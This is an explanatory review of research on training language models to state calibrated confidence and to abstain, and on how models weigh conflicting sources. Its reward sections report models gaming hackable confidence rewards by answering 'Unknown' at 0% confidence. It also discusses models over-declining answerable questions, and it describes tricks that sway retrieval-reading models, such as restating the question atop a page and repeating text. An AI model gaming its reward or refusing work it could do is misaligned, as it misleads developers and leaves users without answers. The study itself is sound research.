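The expected reward is highest when *f* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 for reporting 60% confidence, 0.27 for 90% and 0.20 for 100%. Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

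The point for a right answer is essential because the Brier penalty alone can favor a certainly wrong answer over an honest attempt. Under that penalty, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence loses an average of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it answers "purple" when asked for the capital of France and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing. With the extra point, "purple" still earns 0, but the honest attempt earns an average of 0.36.

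Carpenter and colleagues scored people's confidence by the Brier score alone, but this gave participants no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, because they chose between two images. Someone who was 60% sure of one image had a 40% chance of being right with the other, and the expected penalty was 0.24 either way. A language model usually writes its own answer, so it can avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

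Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Suppose an examiner picks a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, and the model's answer counts only if its stated confidence *f* is above *t*. A right answer then earns 2(1 − *t*) marks and a wrong one loses 2*t*, so the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) times the reward, as in the exam rule. Averaging over all thresholds gives Damani and colleagues' reward, which is 2*f* − *f*² for a right answer and −*f*² for a wrong one. Stating 70% is like agreeing to answer on every exam whose threshold is below 70%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this link.

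Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs, and removed at least one of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model therefore often had good reason to be unsure. Here are the results on new questions of the same kind:

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
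|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 69% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

For discrimination, chance is 50%. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without squaring.

The figures in the second row are what we would expect from a model that gives every answer 100% confidence and gets 37% of questions wrong. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, the penalty reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy stayed at about 73%.

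The scoring rule also improved discrimination, which feedback on confidence had usually failed to do in people. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it started with no discrimination, while the people in those studies already had some, and because it received far more graded practice than a student could.

Instructing a model to analyse its uncertainty improved its calibration much less than training it with a confidence reward. The model trained only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell to 0.34 when researchers told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis. Its calibration also improved on tasks it had not been trained on, although by less.

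### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Small changes to the penalties can ruin both certainty-based marking and confidence rewards. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are open to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the developer did not intend. A safe reward must give a model its highest expected score when it reports its confidence honestly, and an honest model's expected score must never fall as its chance of being right rises.

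Doubling the Brier penalty violates the second condition. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 50%. At 30%, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average, which is worse than the 0 a model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

The logarithmic score has a similar weakness. Its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. Even if a correct answer earns an extra point, a model scores better by giving up when its chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues report that *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) trained models with a capped version of this score and treated accuracy as secondary. Damani and colleagues warn that rewards based only on calibration can reduce accuracy, particularly in larger models, which may learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

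Tan and colleagues then trained small models with different rewards to see whether this happens in practice. These are the accuracies of a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, on HotpotQA questions with some of the paragraphs removed:

| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
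| Right answers, minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers, minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since the model's chance of being right is more likely to be below 50% on a hard question. By the end of training, models with hackable rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence instead of attempting an answer.

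A hackable reward doesn't always do damage. On one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every level of difficulty. On another, it reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level. Tan and colleagues leave when hacking occurs to future work, so a developer can't assume that a reward is safe because it worked on one set of questions.

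Calling "Unknown" a hack may seem unfair, because a model that says it doesn't know and puts its chance of being right at 0% isn't deceiving anyone. The double penalty also makes giving up worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 50%, the same threshold as a 1-mark penalty sets in an exam. If wrong answers have serious consequences, a developer might want the model to decline some of these questions.

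But with the Brier penalty alone, the model also solved almost none of the easy mathematics problems, though it could otherwise solve 95% of them. A model that stops attempting problems early in training probably also misses the practice that would have taught it to solve them.

The researchers repaired the logarithmic reward by shrinking its penalty to about a fifth of its original size, which brought accuracy on the HotpotQA questions back to normal. However, passing their mathematical test doesn't guarantee good results. A model trained with one reward that passed, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, solved 33% of the easy problems in the second mathematics set, compared with 53% for the model rewarded only for right answers. The theory identifies the best strategy under each reward, but training may not find it.

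Safe rewards can also push confidence in different directions. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model loses (*f* − *p*)², so being 20 points too confident brings the same penalty as being 20 points too cautious. Other rewards still favour honesty but penalise one of these mistakes more heavily. Trained models are never perfectly calibrated, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments they mostly leaned towards the mistake with the smaller penalty. The online course for intelligence analysts, which taught mainly about overconfidence, had a similar one-sided effect.

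### Was the confidence signal already there?

This training might teach a model to judge its own answers, or only to report information it already had. There is good evidence that the model has some of this information beforehand. When Damani and colleagues trained a model only for right answers, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. But the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers separated them 72% of the time, slightly better than the 69% that another copy of the model achieved with its stated confidence after the confidence training.

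Those probabilities were badly calibrated, with an error of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer's words are almost certain by the time it writes them. The training seems to have taught the model to turn a signal it already had into sensible numbers.

The experiments by Kalai and colleagues also suggest that models have such information without special training in confidence. Most of the questions GPT-5-mini declined were ones it would have got wrong, and the other four models became more cautious when the question stated a penalty.

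The results for mathematics are harder to explain in this way. The probabilities of the answer's words separated right answers from wrong ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the confidence-trained model managed 67%. A simple formula for predicting correctness from the internal activity of the model trained only for right answers scored 65% on mathematics but only 55% on HotpotQA. Information about whether an answer is right may be hard to read even where it exists, and the confidence training may have created some of it.

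Damani and colleagues suggest that when the same model solves a problem and judges the solution, the judgement can draw on the model's internal workings. They also cite a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that a model's internal activity contains more information about whether an answer is true than the answer itself does. If that is generally so, training models to state their confidence is easier than training students to do it, because most students have to notice for themselves what they don't know.

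### How often leading models guess

The best public comparison of how often language models guess when they don't know the answer is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer. A model that always gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know scores 100%, and one that declines instead scores 0%.

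The rates differ enormously among the models that companies released or tested in the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the OpenAI figures, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates for Google's two models and notes the increase from Argon to Carbon.

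The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, also seems to matter. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort. These figures don't explain why the companies' models differ so much, because the test measures only the finished models, not how the companies rewarded them in training.

Developers can reduce guessing quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions from the test in between, so the two Astra figures aren't strictly comparable. Results have also improved since the test began. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate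 than to answer correctly.

A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but a much worse rate of roughly 57%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of questions wrong. That is 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right. Many users would still find 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones more useful than a handful of right answers and many refusals.

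Artificial Analysis now gives models some credit for not guessing, which partly answers Kalai and colleagues' complaint about leaderboards. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

This formula can slightly lower a model's score when the model learns more. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one more question in every 100, one that it used to decline. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of 20 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.14.

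## Does a model's calibration carry over to tasks it was not trained on?

Training a language model to state its confidence accurately usually also improves its calibration on subjects it wasn't trained on, though less than on the ones it was. The improvement carries over poorly when the model has to express its confidence in a different way. Models can also learn to say "I don't know" on new subjects, but some then decline questions they could have answered.

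A new task can differ from the training tasks in subject, such as medicine instead of trivia, or in response format, such as comparing two answers instead of rating one. The stakes can also be higher than in training. Most experiments have tested only a change of subject.

### From trivia and mathematics to medicine and law

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on college-level questions, school mathematics problems and trivia. Each model first answered every question ten times. The researchers counted how many of the ten answers agreed, then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right.

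They trained the model to state this accuracy, with a little random noise added, as its confidence. For example, if answers that came up eight times out of ten were right only 35% of the time, the model learned to state a confidence of about 35%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they trained the model on its own most common answers, whether or not they were right.

The researchers then tested the models on new questions from the same three sets, and on three sets the models had not practised. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

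| Test questions | Practised? | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| College subjects | Yes | 52% → 67% | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 53% → 77% | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| Trivia | Yes | 75% → 86% | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 67% → 73% | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Medicine | No | 71% → 75% | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| Law | No | 58% → 63% | 0.33 → 0.20 |

The calibration errors measured before training are exaggerated for the practised subjects, because the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed. The remaining questions were harder, and GPT-4.1-mini got only 21% of the mathematics problems right. It is fairer to compare the errors after training, which were 0.04 to 0.08 on practised subjects and 0.18 to 0.20 on new ones.

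Calibration on questions about common misconceptions seems to have become worse, although the increase in error was not statistically significant. Llama's error on the same questions rose from 0.08 to 0.18. Both models got about 80% of these questions right, so their usual high confidence was appropriate. Practice on much harder questions probably taught the models to state lower confidence, much as the intelligence analysts' course made the analysts more underconfident on true-or-false statements.

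But the models learned to do more than lower their confidence scores. GPT-4.1-mini became significantly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on common misconceptions and medicine, which lower scores alone would not have achieved. Its gain in law was not significant.

Training on several subjects probably helped. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on one of the three sets and tested it on the other two, calibration error fell in all six combinations, but discrimination improved significantly in only three. In one of those three, the model was trained on trivia and tested on mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 21% to 6%, so the gain is hard to interpret. This narrower training worked more like feedback on people, which usually corrected their overconfidence without improving their discrimination.

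### Rating one answer or comparing two

In a second task, the model saw two questions and picked the one it was more likely to answer correctly, without stating a number. Steyvers and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-4.1-mini only to rate single answers, some only to compare questions, and some to do both. The table shows the copies' discrimination on the three subjects they were not trained on. For comparisons, discrimination is how often the model picked the question on which its ten answers had agreed more.

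| Training | Rating: misconceptions, medicine, law | Comparing: misconceptions, medicine, law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 71%, 58% | 59%, 67%, 55% |
| Rating only | 73%, 75%, 63% | 57%, 67%, 50% |
| Comparing only | 63%, 69%, 58% | 68%, 75%, 58% |
| Both | 76%, 79%, 66% | 71%, 78%, 71% |

Training a model to rate its answers or to compare questions carried over to new subjects, but hardly at all to the other task. Training on both tasks gave better results than training on either alone, and reduced calibration error to 0.15 in both medicine and law. Some of that advantage may have come from seeing more examples. Training on both also made Llama better at rating its answers, but no better at comparing questions than training on comparisons alone.

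Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate routines for rating their confidence on one question and comparing it across two, instead of one general sense of how sure they were. This is surprising, because a model could compare two questions by rating its confidence on each and picking the higher number.

People's gains in calibration also depend on the task. How much the intelligence analysts improved on one question format did not predict how much they improved on the other, and gains from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over to only some related tasks.

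The models' calibration seems to have carried over to new subjects better than that of the people who practised on general questions and then answered questions about petroleum engineering. But those people had practised on only one kind of question, while the models were trained on three sets. A fairer comparison would give people equally varied practice.

### Confidence rewards on new subjects

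Calibration gains from reinforcement learning with a confidence reward have also carried over to new subjects, but again only partly. After training their model on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues tested it on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. Its calibration error on these averaged 0.21, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA, but this was still much lower than the 0.40 measured before training. Training that rewarded only right answers raised the error on the new datasets to 0.46.

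Discrimination carried over better than calibration, averaging 68% on the new sets compared with 69% on HotpotQA. The model may have learned something general about which of its answers are doubtful, while its confidence scores remained suited to the difficulty of its training questions.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence was consistent across repeated attempts at the same question. If it answers "Paris" with 70% confidence and then "Lyon" with 60%, at least one number is too high, because only one answer can be right. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence in its different answers added up to about 100%. On new subjects the total was often higher than 100%, though the excess was smaller than for a model trained without the confidence reward.

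Training that improves a model's calibration on new subjects can also reduce its accuracy on them. Before training one model on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty. On other subjects, its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.25 without this first step, but its accuracy was 44% instead of 51%. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its knowledge.

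Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured a model's confidence by how far its 16 answers to the same question agreed in meaning, rather than by a number the model stated. In training, right answers earned more reward for agreeing with the other attempts and wrong ones earned more for disagreeing, so the model learned to give consistent answers when it was right and varied answers when it was wrong.

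The researchers trained three small models on HotpotQA, then tested them on it and on three other sets of trivia, web-search and general questions. The last two columns average the results for those three sets:

| Model | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: discrimination | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.29 → 0.10 | 71% → 91% | 0.13 → 0.11 | 76% → 81% |
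| Qwen | 0.31 → 0.12 | 84% → 93% | 0.24 → 0.11 | 77% → 85% |
| Mistral | 0.26 → 0.10 | 77% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.14 | 73% → 78% |

Every model improved on the new sets, but by less than on HotpotQA. The tests of transfer were also fairly easy, since all four sets consist of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

### Predicting whether a long task will succeed

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A useful agent would warn its user early if it was likely to fail. To do this, the model has to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed, because every step can look reasonable in an attempt that eventually fails.

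Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step, the model chose an action and gave a probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, which compared this probability with the outcome, usually by the Brier score.

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but Hathidara acknowledges that the model had largely learned how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The model succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones.

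The model also became somewhat better at predicting which tasks it would fail, with discrimination rising from 69% to between 74% and 79% in the first three steps. Without training, its default answer at the first step was 50% on each of 64 tasks. Similarly, nearly all the psychology students predicted a B-plus before their first exam.

However, the model did not become measurably better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Hathidara had chosen this in advance as the main test. An agent that can predict only which tasks are hard can suggest giving them to someone else, but it can't warn that the current attempt is going wrong.

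The model did improve at telling attempts apart in a second simulated environment, at least in the first few steps. Hathidara calls this "transfer", but the model had trained again in that environment. The result shows that the method works in more than one environment, but not whether confidence learned on household tasks would carry over to other work.

### Do models decline questions they could answer?

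A model that learns to decline difficult questions may keep declining when the questions get easier. Yu and colleagues retested the *Rewarding Doubt* method, which trains a model for accurate confidence rather than correct answers. After training on HotpotQA, their Mistral model declined 34.5% of HotpotQA questions, yet its accuracy stayed at about 25%, so it seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

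The model declined 27.6% of questions on one of the new sets, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 19%. It probably declined many questions that it could have answered before, though it may also have become worse at answering.

Other methods of teaching abstention can cause the same problem. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several on small models, using 656 factual questions for the main training. One method used pairs of replies to teach the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On a test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, this method lowered Llama's accuracy to 69.6%, while the others kept it above 87%.

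Pan and colleagues' own method adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. The model attempts each question eight times, and *p* is the share of correct answers among the attempts where it doesn't abstain. Abstaining then earns a bonus of 1 − 2*p*, which is 1 if every answer is wrong and −1 if every answer is right. The method preserved accuracy, but it improved abstention over a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets.

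Other evidence suggests that abstention can carry over. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a small model trained to decline unanswerable questions also did so more reliably on two tests it had not been trained on. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) is less encouraging about ordinary fine-tuning. It cites earlier research in which the ability to abstain generalised poorly across subjects.

A high rate of refusal doesn't by itself show that a model is too cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which the paper describes as excessive. But declining can also reduce the number of invented answers. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama invented descriptions for 30% and Gemma for 59%, because Llama declined more often.

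In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research findings, each with an option to abstain (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026). When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, three Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra 63% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response. On average, the models abstained only 5 percentage points more often. Abstention rose most for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by 11 points each, and only these two increases were statistically significant.

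Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake if the right answer was on the list. That is harsh, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding should abstain whether or not the answer is listed. Such a model also couldn't tell when the answer was missing. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, so at least some of its abstentions were probably justified.

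### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

Developers train many recent models to write out their reasoning before answering, mainly using problems with answers that a program can check. Almost all of these problems have a solution, so the models may learn to always give one.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that nobody could answer properly. Some of these contained false assumptions or left out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The study also compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate but generally less likely to abstain.

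Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general rule, but Kirichenko and colleagues also examined another series of models, whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, also reduced abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites later research with similar results.

Newer models still miss many unanswerable questions. Pan and colleagues tested three leading models from late 2025 on parts of AbstentionBench. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and its companion pages on mathematics, false assumptions and unknown answers list the results. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have:

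| Model | Answer has changed | Unanswerable mathematics | False assumption | Answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 62% | 56% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 68% | 59% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 | 20% | 62% | 67% | 83% |

When these models abstained, they were usually right to. In mathematics, none of them declined a problem it should have answered. But judging by the percentages, each column covers only about 20 to 60 unanswerable questions, so small differences mean little.

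The first column may also be unfair to newer models. The original test counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the models' training data ended, but a newer model may know the updated answer. We also can't tell from these scores whether reasoning training still weakens abstention, because there are no versions of the same models without that training.

### Raising the stakes

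A model should abstain more readily when mistakes are more serious. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, *c* points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *c* from each score and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 1, 0 and −*c*/(1 − *c*), which is the exam penalty with a confidence threshold of *c*.

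Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed under this rule. If a model is right less than 40% of the time at first and "I don't know" earns 0.4 points, declining everything scores better than attempting everything. Once the model always declines, it gives no correct answers for training to reward, so it can't learn to try again. One small model learned to decline every training problem.

Arora and colleagues fixed this by training the model to maximise a weighted sum of the logarithm of its chance of being right and the logarithm of its chance of not being wrong. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so training still pushes the model strongly towards attempting problems even if it never gets one right. Trained this way, the same small model got 21% of the problems right and declined to answer 58%.

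The researchers also varied *c* and told the model how careful to be, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". The most cautious instruction reduced a larger model's wrong answers on problems from a difficult mathematics competition from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

The model's score on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history and medicine, also rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as these instructions became more cautious. The score combines how often the model abstained when it should have with how often its abstentions were justified. A similar model without this training scored 0.59.

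The score is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because a model that declines every question scores 0.67 when half of them are unanswerable. The model clearly followed the instruction on new subjects, but the score alone doesn't show that it declined the right questions. It had also practised the instructions, so the experiment can't show whether it would be more careful with a medical question without being told to.

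### Doubtful reasoning, confident answers

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but don't use it to abstain. Arora and colleagues' model was more consistent, at least in their published examples, where it wrote that it was not confident of solving a problem and then answered "I don't know".

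The confidence a model states can also depend on how its answer is worded. A Llama model that Yu and colleagues trained with Damani and colleagues' reward gave different confidence levels to differently worded versions of the same answer. Yu and colleagues mention other methods that train a model to hedge according to how consistent its answers are. These deal with the problem more directly than training the model to state a number.

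None of these experiments tested whether calibration training makes a model more honest in other ways, such as admitting that it took a shortcut, and there is little reason to assume it does. The confidence reward depends only on whether the model's stated confidence matches the outcome, and GPT-4.1-mini did not learn to compare two answers even after it learned to rate one.

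## Can models be trained to judge sources as fact-checkers do?

Training can make language models use information about credibility more consistently, but it is unclear whether training can teach them to investigate an unfamiliar source. Like students, models often rely on features that a page's author controls, and sometimes overlook flaws they can identify when asked. Systems built to support lateral reading usually find relevant pages but miss many of the questions human assessors think a reader should ask.

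### What makes a page persuasive to a model

A model with a search tool usually answers from extracts of several web pages in its prompt, and these may disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave early models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two real extracts that supported opposite answers. They then edited the extracts to see which changes made the models adopt an extract's answer more often.

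Adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a text either made no difference to its influence on the models' answers or slightly reduced it. Several historians in the fact-checker study, by contrast, gave credit for references. Adding a single line at the top stating that the text was about the question, which is even easier than adding references, increased its influence substantially.

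The experiment doesn't show how well the models judged publishers, because the researchers left out web addresses and dates and told the models to use only the text. A fact-checker could not have read laterally under those rules either. The models are also old. Similarity between the question and the extract strongly predicted the winner for every model except GPT-4, so stronger models may depend less on similarity.

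In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that conflicted on one fact, such as a fictional person's profession, and attributed each table to an invented source. Nearly all the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

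Simply repeating a claim could reverse these preferences. The researchers set a government agency against social media accounts and measured how far repetition shifted the models' preference towards the social media claim:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 |
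| One table attributed to two accounts | 6.2 |

Adding a second account, which could count as extra evidence, made little difference unless the text also appeared twice. Repeating the same account's table adds no evidence, but it had almost as much effect as adding a second account with its own table. Students can make a similar mistake when a search returns several copies of one false story.

The models had to pick an answer without writing out their reasoning, though doing so might have helped them notice the repetition. In another version, they could reply that the question couldn't be answered. Nothing in the prompt showed which table was right, but eight of the 13 models gave that reply an average probability below 10%.

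### Can models use what they know about a source?

Students often choose lateral reading in a multiple-choice question but don't do it when they evaluate a real page. Models' stated judgments can also differ from their behavior. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing an extract was, the ratings were only weakly related to which extracts the models sided with. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models named one source but favored the other when the two disagreed about a fact.

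The most detailed test of this gap is *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), which used six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models read a simulated workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number. One source, an analyst, sometimes supported an estimate with statistics that could not be right.

In one case, the analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed with a company, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error of that percentage is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should have been about 3.5 points wide, but the analyst's was 0.06 points wide.

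Every model spotted this flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review the analyst's claim on its own. In the chat, they often still gave the analyst considerable weight. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Claude Opus 4.5 moved about two-thirds of the way from the others' average to the analyst's estimate, whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

That average combines different results for the three kinds of flaw. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on Claude Opus 4.5's estimate, averaged over chats with different amounts of disagreement. An equal share would be 25%.

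| Flaw | Spotted on its own | Influence with no statistics | Influence with valid statistics | Influence with flawed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval far too narrow | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| P-value too low for the study's design | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Correlation implausibly high | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

The model gave the narrow interval no more weight than no statistics, which is arguably reasonable. It seldom recognised the flaw in the p-value even when shown the p-value on its own, so its mistake there was mostly a failure to recognise the flaw. The correlation is the only clear case of a model failing to use what it could recognise, because the flawed correlation made the analyst more influential.

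In its written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the narrow interval in 29% of the chats that contained it, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one chat, it called the interval "suspicious" and then decided to give the analyst's work significant weight.

### Does a checklist help?

Pradhan and Goley found that a general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. They also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical problems to look for. They conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that trusted impossible statistics much less also trusted valid ones less.

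Their figures are more encouraging if we look at discernment. In this table, 0 means the model followed the other sources and 1 means it followed the analyst:

| Model | Valid statistics, before → after checklist | Impossible statistics, before → after checklist | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
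| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.28 |

The checklist made these models more suspicious, but it also made them better at separating valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap in trust between the two kinds of statistics also widened for the three other models, although two of them came to trust both kinds more. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that someone would have to know about the flaw in advance to write such a checklist. The problem with a website checklist is instead that the site's owner can prepare for it.

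Training may have to do more for source evaluation than for confidence, where it can often draw on a signal the model already has. Pradhan and Goley looked in two open models for a similar signal about the statistics. They could detect one when the model saw the claim alone, but hardly at all when it saw the claim among four sources. The signal may still have been there in a form their method couldn't detect. They suggest training models on problems where some of the supplied information is false and has to be checked.

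These experiments suggest that someone might mislead a model by restating the likely question at the top of a page, publishing the same text in several places and adding very precise statistics. But the researchers tested these tricks separately, on text they supplied themselves. A search engine that removes duplicates would make repeated publication less effective. The leading models of late 2026 are also newer than any in these tests.

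### Giving models a publisher's record

A system can look up a publisher before the model reads its article. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) collects 6,709 short profiles of news outlets, based on a volunteer-run website that rates media bias. Models wrote much better profiles when they could retrieve outside information, and the profiles helped both people and models.

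*MEDIAREF* (2026) describes a way to produce these profiles automatically. The system searches for an outlet's history, ownership, political bias and record with fact-checkers. One model extracts relevant passages from the results, and another drafts a profile and revises it to include the evidence. Each profile links to its sources so that readers can check them.

This is close to lateral reading, because the evidence comes from outside the outlet's own site. But the system's designers have already decided what to look up, whereas fact-checkers have to decide that themselves. A profile of a newspaper also doesn't show who funds a guest columnist, and a new site may have no record to find.

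Models don't always make good use of information about a source's credibility. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) reports that putting credibility labels in the prompt had only a limited effect on ChatGPT. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples, with a credibility label on each document, to teach them to base their answers on the labels. This training teaches a model to use credibility judgments it is given, but not to judge sources itself.

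*CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility without labels, based on how closely it resembles the other documents retrieved. The method kept its advantage when the researchers added more unreliable documents. Agreement is useful evidence when documents are independent, but the method could fail badly if most of the results were copies of one false story. A fact-checker would look for the original source and count the copies as one source.

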